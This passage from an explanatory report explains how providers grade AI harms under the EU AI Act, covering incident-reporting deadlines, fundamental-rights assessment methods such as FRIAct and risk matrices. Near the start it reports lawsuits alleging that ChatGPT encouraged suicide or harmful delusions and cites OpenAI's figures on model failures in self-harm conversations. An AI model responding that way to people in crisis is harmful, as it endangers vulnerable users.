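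The figure is not a count of harms. Many of these people were presumably in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them. A hazardous situation arises when the chatbot responds badly to someone at risk, and even then most people will not die.

OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the remaining 9% should not be multiplied by 1.2 million. It has since replaced these models. The probability of a death therefore remains unknown, so a provider following ISO's advice would evaluate the risk on severity.

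The severity depends on the outcome, so this hazard needs several rows. Death has the highest level on every scale. A suicide attempt with full recovery is probably "serious" on the five-level ISO scale, because the person needs medical treatment. Deeper depression could be anything from "minor" to "critical", depending on how long it lasts and what it stops the person from doing. Hurt feelings after a clumsy refusal are "negligible".

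Experts will not always agree on the grades. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether its models' responses in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, even though they had the full text. Someone who has to predict a user's health months ahead has much less information.

Users and families have sued OpenAI over such conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued in California in August 2025. Seven more suits followed there in November. The plaintiffs in those seven cases allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or into harmful delusions, and that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. Their legal claims include assisted suicide and negligence. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress and guide people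 towards real-world support.

A death receives the same severity grade whether ChatGPT helped the person to die or failed to dissuade them. These are very different kinds of conduct, and a court may treat them differently, but a developer can grade the harm now, without waiting for the courts to decide what ChatGPT caused.

### What the AI Act calls a serious incident

After release, the grade of a harm can also decide whether a provider must report it. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

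- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to clarify them. It says serious harm to health can include a life-threatening illness, a new or prolonged hospital stay, an intervention to prevent lasting damage, a chronic or serious psychological disease, and temporary impairment of a body function. Read literally, temporary impairment includes a sprained ankle, which is "minor" on the five-level ISO scale.

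The part of the definition about rights omits the word "serious". Read literally, the Act would make a provider report every infringement of an obligation meant to protect rights, however small, but only serious harm to health. The Commission proposes a narrower reading, under which providers would report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

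This reverses the imbalance, since one patient's longer hospital stay would be reportable but one person's wrongful exclusion from a job because of her ethnicity would not. The Commission has a practical point, but lawmakers did not include the word "serious" here. An OECD definition that the Commission quotes does include it, and requires only a "serious violation of human rights", not a large-scale one. The draft also isn't entirely consistent, as its examples of indirect harm include a single person refused a loan because of a wrong credit score.

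The final text may differ from the draft. The Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by August 2025 but published the draft that September, and its later plans still listed the guidance as in preparation.

### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Providers must report as soon as they have established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within these limits:

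| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (one that harms people's collective interests across several EU countries) | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A death must be reported as soon as a causal link is suspected. A provider has five times as long to report a death as a wrecked power substation, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of harm to the individual. Presumably lawmakers wanted the fastest warning of events that could spread.

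A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes, so a provider that retrains a faulty model before telling them could break the law.

Article 73 makes an exception for providers of AI medical devices, who report only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. Since the July 2026 amendment, many companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model report to the Commission's AI Office instead. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendment line by line.

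A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not normally cover a suicide linked to one. But providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health.

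artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the Article's start date, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But providers presumably have no high-risk systems to report on until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

### Grading the emergency-call outcomes

In the emergency-call example, the 24 callers whose rankings stay too low fall into four groups. The last column assumes that the delay caused the outcome.

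| Outcome of the delay | Callers a year | ISO, five levels | Reportable under the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 4, together with permanent injuries | Catastrophic | Yes, within 10 days |
| Permanent injury, such as lasting heart damage | Included in the 4 | Critical | Yes, within 15 days |
| Extra surgery or a longer hospital stay, then full recovery | Some of the other 20 | Serious | Yes, within 15 days |
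| Half an hour more of pain and fear | The rest of the 20 | Negligible | No |

The provider's figures combine deaths with permanent injuries. This is enough for ISO's three-level scale, where both are "significant", but to use the five-level scale the provider has to find out how many of the four died. It also needs to know what happened to the other 20. Depending on what happened to them, the system causes between four and 24 reportable incidents a year.

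The draft guidance excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. The provider could hardly rely on this exclusion by blaming the dispatchers for leaving the rankings unchanged, since dispatchers miss one error in four. The Commission gives a very similar example of indirect harm, in which an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses the illness.

Establishing that the delay changed the outcome for a particular patient is harder. A man who dies of a heart attack after waiting 20 minutes might have died anyway. The provider needs only a reasonable likelihood, not proof, but somebody has to notice that the man who died was the caller the system ranked too low. If the hospital doesn't report back to the control room, the provider may never learn of any of the four cases, and the time limits will not start.

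## How is harm to a fundamental right graded?

Hospitals record physical injuries, but no comparable records exist for losses of privacy. A team that grades harm to rights can borrow from judges, who decide whether an interference is justified, and from lawyers who specialize in human rights impact assessment, who estimate, usually in advance, how severe an interference would be. Their answers can differ. A prison sentence severely interferes with liberty but is usually lawful, while a shop that keeps its customers' phone numbers for no reason interferes only slightly with their rights but may still be breaking the law.

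### How lawyers test an interference

A lawyer first identifies which rights are involved. When the system in the emergency-call example ranks a heart attack too low, these include the right to life (Article 2 of the Charter) and the right to health care under the conditions set by national law (Article 35). If this happens more often to callers who don't speak the language well, the lawyer adds the right to non-discrimination, because Article 21 forbids discrimination based on language.

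Some rights are easy to miss. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a law professor's guide for researchers applying for EU funding, includes the example of a companion robot for schoolchildren. The robot could affect freedom of thought and religion, and cultural diversity, as well as the rights most people would think of, which are the right to education and the rights of the child.

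The lawyer then asks whether the right is *absolute* or *qualified*. Nobody may limit an absolute right for any purpose. The bans on torture and slavery are the standard examples, so if an AI system recommended depriving a detainee of sleep, a police force could not defend the system by showing that it prevented crimes. Most rights, including privacy, free expression and property, are qualified, which means the law can limit them for a good enough reason.

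The right to life doesn't fit neatly into either group. The European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty that all EU countries have signed, permits force that is absolutely necessary, for example to defend somebody from violence. States must also take reasonable steps to protect life, but they can't guarantee it. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible if a structural fault in its hospital services deprives patients of life-saving emergency treatment and the authorities knew or should have known about the fault but did not act. A lawyer could try to apply this to an ambulance service that knows its software fails one group of callers three times as often as others. A service that hadn't checked for such failures would have a poor defence, because the ruling also covers faults that the authorities should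 have known about.

Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting qualified rights. A limitation must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and either serve an aim of general interest or protect other people's rights.

The *essence* of a right is its core, which no aim can justify removing. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show roughly where the essence of privacy begins. *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a law that made phone companies store records of who called whom, when and from where. The Court found that the law interfered with privacy particularly seriously but did not compromise its essence, because the records did not reveal what people said. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications does compromise the essence.

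*Proportionality* has three parts, which the privacy of emergency callers can illustrate. Suppose the provider keeps every recording indefinitely in order to improve its model:

- **Suitability:** Do the recordings help to improve the model? Probably they do.
- **Necessity:** Could the provider get the same improvement with less intrusion, for instance by deleting recordings after a year? If so, keeping them indefinitely fails the test here.
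- **Balance:** If only indefinite storage would work, is the improvement worth keeping recordings of people at some of the worst moments of their lives?

Lawyers use a similar test for *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a rule or practice that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The call-ranking model treats all speech the same way, but its errors fall disproportionately on callers with limited command of the language. The provider would need a legitimate aim, which it has, and would have to show that the disadvantage is appropriate and necessary to achieve that aim. That would be difficult to show if adding a few hundred hours of accented speech to the training data could remove most of the difference in error rates.

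Judges apply these tests to laws and official decisions, usually with both sides present. The AI Act gives similar work to banks and insurers. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues note that the Act gives no criterion for balancing rights, which they consider a particular problem when a private company has to do the balancing.

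The tests also give only a yes-or-no result, so a provider that finds 40 possible interferences needs a measure of severity to decide which to deal with first.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

The best-known measure comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles apply to companies in every industry. They define the severity of an impact by three characteristics:

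- *scale*, or how grave the impact is
- *scope*, or how many people it affects
- *irremediability*, or how far it is impossible to restore the people affected to a situation at least as good as before

An impact can be severe on only one of these criteria. A single death is severe even though its scope is only one person. A leak of medical records may do each patient little visible damage, but it can involve very many patients, and nobody can make the information secret again.

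| Harm | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A welfare office wrongly stops a woman's benefits for three months | High if she can't pay her rent | Everyone whom the system wrongly flags | Low for the money, high if she loses her home |
| Somebody leaks a year of emergency-call recordings | Varies from call to call | Up to 200,000 calls | High |
| A caller dies after a wrong ranking | Very high | Small | Total |

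The Principles were meant to help companies set priorities. A company that can't address every impact at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. By this rule, the welfare office should look for claimants who are about to be evicted before it corrects its other errors, even if other claimants have lost more money.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, uses nearly the same criteria in HUDERIA, its method for assessing what AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. HUDERIA has four parts:

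1. An analysis of the system's context, to find risk factors and decide how much further work the system needs
2. Consultation with the people whom the system could affect
3. An assessment of each potential impact by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability
4. A plan to prevent or reduce the harm and, if necessary, compensate for it

Much of the severity grade depends on the first two parts. The welfare office might conclude from its own files that three months without benefits is a temporary loss of money. If claimants explained that people in their position have no savings and that local landlords evict after two missed payments, the office would have to raise its grades for scale and irremediability.

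### Mantelero's method: a grade for each right

Mantelero (2024) proposes a method specifically for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27. The assessor first describes the system and identifies the rights it could affect. For each right, the assessor then rates four things:

- the probability of an adverse effect
- exposure, meaning how many people it could reach
- the gravity of the effect
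- the effort needed to reverse it

Probability and exposure determine the level of likelihood, and gravity and effort determine the level of severity. Likelihood and severity determine one overall level for the right. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the scale as having four levels, from low to very high. Mantelero does not use numbers or calculate a total for the system.

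The four factors look like the UN criteria plus probability, except that Mantelero's method treats the number of people affected as part of likelihood, while the Guiding Principles treat it as part of severity. A team that takes a severity grade from a UN-style assessment and adds exposure from Mantelero's method would therefore count the same people twice.

Assessors grade the harm to each right before weighing rights against each other. If a system seriously limits privacy, the assessor must record the limitation as serious even if the system also saves lives. Otherwise, a team that believes in its product could lower every grade because of the product's benefits, and readers couldn't tell how much privacy had been given up. This order also fits the CEN-CENELEC definition of harm, under which an interference counts whether or not it is justified.

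Mantelero criticises several older models, including the Canadian and Dutch governments' tools and the version of HUDERIA that the Alan Turing Institute drafted. In Canada's tool, an example of what he is trying to avoid, officials answer a long questionnaire and their total points put the system in one of four impact levels. An official who sees only the level can't tell whether the points came from a threat to people's liberty or from poor documentation.

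The 2026 guide uses Mantelero's method for research projects. According to Rijo, it also warns against assessing all rights through a data protection assessment, because assessors then justify their decisions in data protection terms and pay little attention to anything else. The warning matters more now that deployers may copy parts of their data protection assessment into the FRIA. An ambulance service that did so might detail who can access the recordings but omit who waits longest for an ambulance.

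The guide was prepared for the Commission's research department but is not official EU guidance. Rijo also found that the websites it cites were last consulted between January and May 2024, and that the guide mentions only the original AI Act, so readers need to check its legal details against the amended text.

Organisations can already use the method without paying a consultant. Mantelero led the working group that developed a version of it in Catalonia, according to an interview published by APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that in October 2026 the authority released free software in which users rate four indicators for each affected right.

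### What makes an interference serious

An assessor still has to decide what counts as "high" gravity. *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights*, by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, addresses how to measure the seriousness of an interference. Court judgments are one place to look for an answer, because judges have to compare interferences when they apply the proportionality test, which requires a stronger reason for a more serious interference.

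In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), for instance, Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and a phone wanted to know who owned the SIM cards used in the phone over 12 days. The Court of Justice found that the interference with the owners' privacy was not serious, because their names and addresses alone would reveal little about their private lives. The police could therefore obtain the data to investigate an ordinary crime. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, by contrast, the stored records could reveal people's habits, movements and social contacts, and the law covered practically the whole population of Europe. The Court also considered that people could feel under constant surveillance if they did not know when their data was being used.

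A team could turn such reasoning into a scale for privacy by asking how much the data reveal, how many people they concern and whether those people know. For the ambulance service, it might look like this:

| What the service does | Possible grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the time and number of each call | Low | The data show that somebody called, but not why |
| Keeps full recordings for a year and tells callers | High | The recordings reveal illnesses, addresses and family quarrels |
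| Keeps full recordings and secretly shares them with insurers | Very high | Callers can't object, and may pay more for insurance |

With a scale like this, an assessor can cite a court judgment when a manager calls the grade exaggerated. Such a scale will be harder to build for other rights, because the Court has decided many cases about stored data but far fewer that would help to grade a slightly worse chance of prompt treatment. A provider also has to predict how its customers will use a product, whereas judges know what a law allows.

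### FRIAct: a score out of 100

Cosentini and colleagues go further than Mantelero by turning the assessment into numbers. Their method, FRIAct, combines a questionnaire about the system with a matrix of rights.

The questionnaire begins with open questions about the system's purpose and the people it affects. Multiple-choice questions follow, and each answer has a risk level from 1 to 10, or a range from which the assessor chooses. On human oversight, for example:

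| Role of the system | Risk level |
|---|---|
| It only gives a human decision-maker additional information | 1–2 |
| Its decisions take effect only after human review or approval | 3–4 |
| The decision relies on it, but a human can override it | 5–10 |
| It decides alone, and nobody can override it | Blocking |

A *blocking* answer stops the assessment until somebody changes the system. A system is also blocked if none of its data is under quality control, if nobody can explain or verify its outputs, or if its users could not correct unfair behaviour. Otherwise, the assessor averages the levels within each section and then averages the sections to get the questionnaire risk indicator (QRI).

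The matrix can cover all 50 rights in the Charter. A guide explains each right and suggests questions, such as whether people can contest the system's outputs (for the right to a fair trial). For each right, the assessor gives a score from 1 to 10 for the intensity of the worst conceivable harm, the effort needed to remedy it, and its likelihood. FRIAct averages intensity and effort to get severity, then multiplies severity by the probability of occurrence to get the *impact significance* (IS). Before release, the probability is simply the likelihood score. The final score for right $j$ is

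$$FR_j = 0.3 \times \text{QRI} + 0.7 \times \text{IS}_j$$

with both parts on a scale up to 100. A system passes if its score is below 50. From 50 to 75 it needs mitigation or monitoring, and at 75 or more the developer can't build it as planned. Cosentini and colleagues say openly that the weights and the thresholds are arbitrary and that others should refine them.

They test the method on an invented system, LoanLens, with which a bank scores loan applicants. A chatbot gives staff the score and answers questions about the applicant, and staff make the final decision. The six sections of the questionnaire have an average of 3.1 out of 10. For human dignity, the matrix contains these scores:

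- Intensity: 10
- Effort of remediation: 2
- Likelihood: 1

Severity is therefore 6, and so is the impact significance. If 3.1 out of 10 becomes 31 out of 100, the final score is

$$0.3 \times 31 + 0.7 \times 6 = 13.5$$

LoanLens passes easily, although its worst conceivable effect on dignity has the highest possible intensity. It passes mainly because that effect is unlikely, but also because the formula averages intensity with effort. FRIAct describes an intensity of 9 or 10 as profound and "possibly irreversible", and an effort of 1 or 2 as trivial. A harm could hardly be both, but when an assessor enters this combination, the formula produces a medium harm.

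The averaging also caps the score. With an intensity of 10 and an effort of 2, the impact significance can't exceed 60, even if the harm is almost certain. Adding the worst possible questionnaire result gives a final score of 72, so FRIAct would never rule out the system on this score alone.

The example also leaves out some important rights. It scores nine, including the right to marry and the freedom to conduct a business, but not non-discrimination, privacy or data protection. Cosentini and colleagues say that biased credit scores could harm foreigners, women and people with disabilities. Their matrix includes the integration of people with disabilities, but it has no row for recording that the system rejects foreigners more often. Readers may overlook a missing row more easily than a wrong score.

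FRIAct keeps a separate score for each right, and its blocking answers can stop a system that would otherwise have a good average. Its questions require a team to write down facts about data and oversight, and a second assessor can see exactly where they disagree with the first. These strengths don't depend on the final formula, so a team could use the questionnaire and the guide to the Charter without it.

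### The emergency-call system, right by right

The provider of the call-ranking system could rate three rights with Mantelero's four factors. Exposure is very high for all of them because the system ranks every call. These are reasonable ratings for the rest, though not the only possible ones:

| Right | Probability | Gravity | Effort to reverse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Low | Very high | Very high | Four deaths or permanent injuries in 8,000 life-threatening calls |
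| Health care | Low | Medium | Medium | 24 life-threatening calls stay too low, and 20 of these callers avoid death and permanent injury |
| Non-discrimination | Very high | High | High | The system ranks too low 3% of life-threatening calls from one group and 1% from the other |

The rating for life includes permanent injuries, which a careful assessor would record under the right to physical integrity. The probability is low for an individual caller, at 1 in 2,000, but somebody will almost certainly die or suffer permanent injury every year. The provider should state both facts next to the grade.

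The rating for non-discrimination depends even more on what the provider counts as the harm. If the harm is a wrong ranking, it happens to 24 of the 800 callers with limited command of the language, and the probability is low. If the harm is a lower chance of being ranked correctly, it happens to all 800, and the provider has already measured it. The second reading is better because discrimination is about how a group fares compared with others. The gravity is high because an ambulance may be late as a result. The provider can retrain the model for future callers, but that can't reverse the harm to last year's callers.

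Now suppose that the provider reported a single result for the whole system. It could use the overall error rate, which is 96 in 8,000, or 1.2%. A different system that made errors at this rate for everybody would have the same total:

| Yearly average | The example system | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, callers with limited command of the language | 24 (3%) | 9.6 (1.2%) |
| Errors, other callers | 72 (1%) | 86.4 (1.2%) |
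| **All errors** | **96** | **96** |
| Deaths or permanent injuries, callers with limited command of the language | 1 | 0.4 |
| Deaths or permanent injuries, other callers | 3 | 3.6 |
| **All deaths or permanent injuries** | **4** | **4** |

Both systems have the same total, 1.2%. In the first, callers with limited command of the language face three times the danger that other callers do. The second system makes the danger equal for everyone, but leaves other callers slightly worse off than they were under the first. People might prefer either system, but they can't tell from the total alone that there is a choice to make.

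Averaging the grades for different rights also makes a system look safer when the provider adds rights that the system hardly affects. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the severity grades for life, health care and non-discrimination might be 4, 2 and 3, with an average of 3. If the provider then adds six rights with a grade of 1 each, the average falls to 1.7, between low and medium, although the harm to the first three rights is unchanged.

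FRIAct avoids this because it never averages across rights, but its formula is lenient in other ways. In the example, intensity and effort for the right to life would both be 10. If the assessor scored the likelihood as 1 ("rare"), the impact significance would be 10. The worst possible questionnaire result would bring the final score only to 37, so a system that caused four deaths or permanent injuries a year would pass unless there was a blocking answer.

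For non-discrimination, the score would fall after release for no good reason, because FRIAct then averages the likelihood with a measure of the system's errors. This measure is 10 minus the system's performance on a 10-point scale. The system ranks 98.8% of life-threatening calls high enough, so the measure is about 0.1. If the assessor had scored the likelihood of unequal service as 9 and its severity as 6, the impact significance would be 54 before release and about 27 afterwards, although callers with limited command of the language would be no better off. Using the system's 97% performance for this group would barely help, since it would raise the measure only to 0.3.

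### The Commission's draft template

Deployers may soon have less freedom to choose a method. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire they will have to use for the FRIA (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027.

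The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), from how the deployer will use the system to how people can complain. A separate explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the assessment relates to the provider's duties.

Article 27(1) does not explicitly require a severity grade, but severity is part of the Act's definition of risk, so a deployer can hardly describe a risk properly without saying how severe the harm would be. An ambulance service that wrote only "callers with limited command of the language may wait longer" might satisfy a narrow reading of the Article, but readers would not know whether those callers might wait an extra minute or die because of the delay. Deployers would be wise to include a grade and their reasons for it, even when they aren't asked for one.

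A grading scale in the final template would almost immediately become the standard method for Article 27, whatever researchers thought of it. Without one, authorities will receive thousands of descriptions and have no common way to find the worst cases.

The AI Office also wants to test the draft on real systems. It invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 and, if it has to choose between them, plans to include different sectors, countries and sizes of organisation. The European Commission will later put the template online as an automated tool. This should save time, but people tend to give less thought to a form they can complete in a few clicks. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that the temptation to treat the assessment as a checklist is strong and dangerous. It argues that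 a FRIA must inform the decision to use a system, rather than justify a decision already made.

### Can rights be scored at all?

Some critics reject grading. The digital rights group Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights rather than risks, because people have their rights whatever the level of risk. On this view, a company that grades an interference with privacy as "low" has already started to treat the right as negotiable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" that defeat ordinary arguments about the general good, and they would offer little protection if enough small benefits could outweigh them.

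Critics also object that harms to different rights have no common unit of measurement. Engineers can compare two injuries by days in hospital, but nobody can say how many days of lost privacy equal one unfair trial.

Defenders reply that courts already grade interferences. The decision in *Ministerio Fiscal* depended on whether an interference was serious. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy argues that judges who balance rights rely, at least implicitly, on a scale of light, moderate and serious. In one of his examples, making tobacco companies print health warnings is a light interference with their freedom to do business, while banning all tobacco products would be a serious one. Few people would dispute this ranking, even though business freedom has no unit of measurement.

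This is a good defence of ordinal scales, which only put things in order. It supports saying that storing recordings indefinitely interferes more with privacy than storing them for a year. But it doesn't justify adding, averaging or multiplying the grades, because nobody has shown that the step from "low" to "medium" is as large as the step from "high" to "very high". Mantelero's levels mostly stay within this limit, but FRIAct's formula goes beyond it by treating an intensity of 10 with an effort of 2 as exactly equal to an intensity of 6 with an effort of 6.

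Comparing harms to different rights is harder to defend. Grading both an interference with privacy and one with non-discrimination as "high" suggests that they are about equally bad, even without numbers, and a court ruling on one right provides little evidence for this. But providers can't always avoid the comparison. To make the call-ranking model work better for callers with limited command of the language, the provider may need thousands more recordings of such callers in distress, which would intrude further on the privacy of the group it wants to treat more equally. If it graded neither interference, it would still have to decide whether to collect the recordings, and it probably wouldn't write down its reasons.

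The critics are more persuasive when they warn that a grade can make a harm easier to accept. A manager who would hesitate to write "we accept that this group is more likely to die" may readily sign a form that says "residual impact: medium". A provider can reduce this danger by stating beside every grade who is affected, how, and how much worse off they are than other people. For the call-ranking system, the entry for non-discrimination would read "high: 3% of life-threatening calls ranked too low, against 1% for other callers".

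## How are severity and probability combined?

After grading how bad each harm would be, a provider still has to account for how likely it is. The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the two but does not specify how to combine them. There are three common rules, and the same harm can look urgent under one and trivial under another. A provider can multiply each harm's probability by its severity and add up the results (*expected harm*), look up both in a grid (a *risk matrix*), or set aside the milder harms and estimate probabilities only for the rest (*severity-first screening*).

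### The probability of what?

All three rules require a probability, which depends on how the event is defined. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a single use of an AI system may be very unlikely to cause harm even when at least one harmful use during the year is very likely.

In the emergency-call example, dispatchers leave 24 of the system's 96 low rankings uncorrected each year, and about four of these callers die or suffer permanent injury. That is one in 50,000 calls. If the calls are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is

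$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-4} \approx 98\%$$

The provider would then have to choose a word for the probability. The bands in this table come from *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015), which adapted them from the UK's National Health Service.

| Death or permanent injury … | Probability | Band |
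|---|---|---|
| in a given minute of the year | About 1 in 130,000 | Extremely low |
| on a given call | 1 in 50,000 | Very low |
| on a life-threatening call | 1 in 2,000 | Low |
| on a life-threatening call from somebody with limited command of the language | 1 in 800 | Medium |
| on a life-threatening call that the system ranks too low | 1 in 24 | High |
| at least once in a year | 98% | Very high |

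All six rows are correct, and they use every band in the scheme. A person having a heart attack would care about the third or fourth row. The ambulance service is responsible for all its callers, so it also needs the last row. But that yearly figure depends on the size of the service, so a small town using the same system could go years without a death. The provider should therefore state both the rate of harm and the number of people harmed per year.

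The 98% also depends on the deaths being independent of each other. If they tend to come together, for instance on nights when too few dispatchers are working, more years will pass without any, even though the average is still four.

### Expected harm

To calculate expected harm, the provider multiplies the probability of each event by its severity and adds up the products:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

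Suppose the provider gives 1,000 points to a death or permanent injury and one point to an extra half hour of pain and fear. Suppose also that the other 20 callers whose rankings stay too low suffer only the pain and fear. The expected harm per call is

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000} \times 1{,}000 + \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1 = 0.0201$$

Over 200,000 calls, this comes to 4,020 points a year. The provider would get the same total if it started from life-threatening calls or from minutes. As long as it does the multiplication, the choice of event matters less here than under the other rules.

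The argument for using expected harm is also strong. An authority that oversees thousands of systems will prevent the most total harm if it always reduces expected harm as far as its budget allows. Under any other rule, it will sometimes spend money on one danger when the same money would have saved more people if spent on another.

The points are hard to assign. Nobody can say why a death should count for 1,000 half hours of pain rather than 100,000, and many rights have no natural unit. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, said it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes award money for a violation. In *Bindl*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data. But a provider that used such awards as severity scores would be claiming that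 a certain number of unlawful data transfers is as bad as a death.

Another problem is that a small enough probability can make even a terrible harm look minor. Vatanpour and colleagues collected data on infections in Canadian donated blood and gave each infection a severity value. HIV got 100,000 and hepatitis G, which they considered very mild, got 10. About one donor in a million had HIV and one in 100 had hepatitis G, so both had an expected harm of 0.1. Many people would still want a blood bank to worry more about HIV.

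### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines severity and probability without exact numbers. The team chooses a word for each, and the cell where they meet gives the level of risk. This matrix, from an older British defence standard, appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. Class A is the most serious.

| | Incredible | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
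| Catastrophic | C | C | B | A | A | A |
| Critical | D | C | C | B | A | A |
| Marginal | D | D | C | C | B | A |
| Negligible | D | D | D | C | C | B |

Death is rated "catastrophic", but two teams can put the same risk of death in different classes without either making an arithmetical mistake. A team that thinks of it as four cases a year might call it "frequent" and arrive at class A, while a team that thinks of it as one call in 50,000 might call it "improbable" and arrive at class C.

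Matrices are also coarse. The UK Ministry of Defence calculates that risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100 if each step on both axes is a factor of ten, as is typical when the axes have numbers. Vatanpour and colleagues' "low" category for the blood infections included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

### How a matrix can get the order wrong

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices often can't put risks in the right order. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

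Suppose a hospital compares three software faults. It measures severity by the days a patient would spend in bed, from 0 to 100. It sets the line between "low" and "high" at 50 days for severity and 50% for probability. A fault that is low on both is a low risk, and a fault that is high on one is a medium risk.

| | Probability in a year | Days in bed | Expected days | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
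| Fault A | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Fault B | 15% | 60 | 9 | Medium |
| Fault C | 60% | 15 | 9 | Medium |

Fault A causes patients to lose the most days on average but gets the lowest rating. Someone who cares most about severity could defend rating B above A. Rating C above A is much harder to defend, because C is milder and does less harm overall.

In all three rows, the percentage and the number of days add up to 75. The matrix is wrong about every fault with this total, because it rates the fault as low if the expected harm is at least 12.5 days and as medium if it is less. The hospital would do better by tossing a coin, which is what Cox means by saying that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe harms are rarer than mild ones. That pattern is common, partly because people work hardest to prevent severe harms.

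Moving the hospital's dividing lines would only move the errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post on the proofs, explains that risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe harm has to be less probable to give the same product. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow such a curve. Some risks near every edge between two differently rated cells are therefore in the wrong order.

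Cox then worked out which matrices at least avoid the worst errors. He asked for three things:

- Every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- A small increase in probability and severity never moves a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
- Equal risks get equal ratings, as far as a grid allows.

With three categories and a three-by-three grid, only one matrix meets all three conditions:

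| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium probability | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low probability | Low | Low | Low |

Surprisingly, even the worst harms are a low risk in the bottom row. This is because the lowest probability band goes down to zero, and a tiny probability multiplied by a high severity can still give a tiny risk. The British defence matrix, by contrast, never puts a catastrophe in class D, even one whose probability is rated "incredible".

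That is a mistake only if expected harm is the right standard, as Cox's proofs assume. A military planner who thinks a possible catastrophe always deserves further review would break the rule on purpose.

Other errors are harder to excuse, such as rating the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would probably be a medium risk and the second a high one. But the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. A provider could similarly underrate the risk from an AI system that does a little harm in every conversation.

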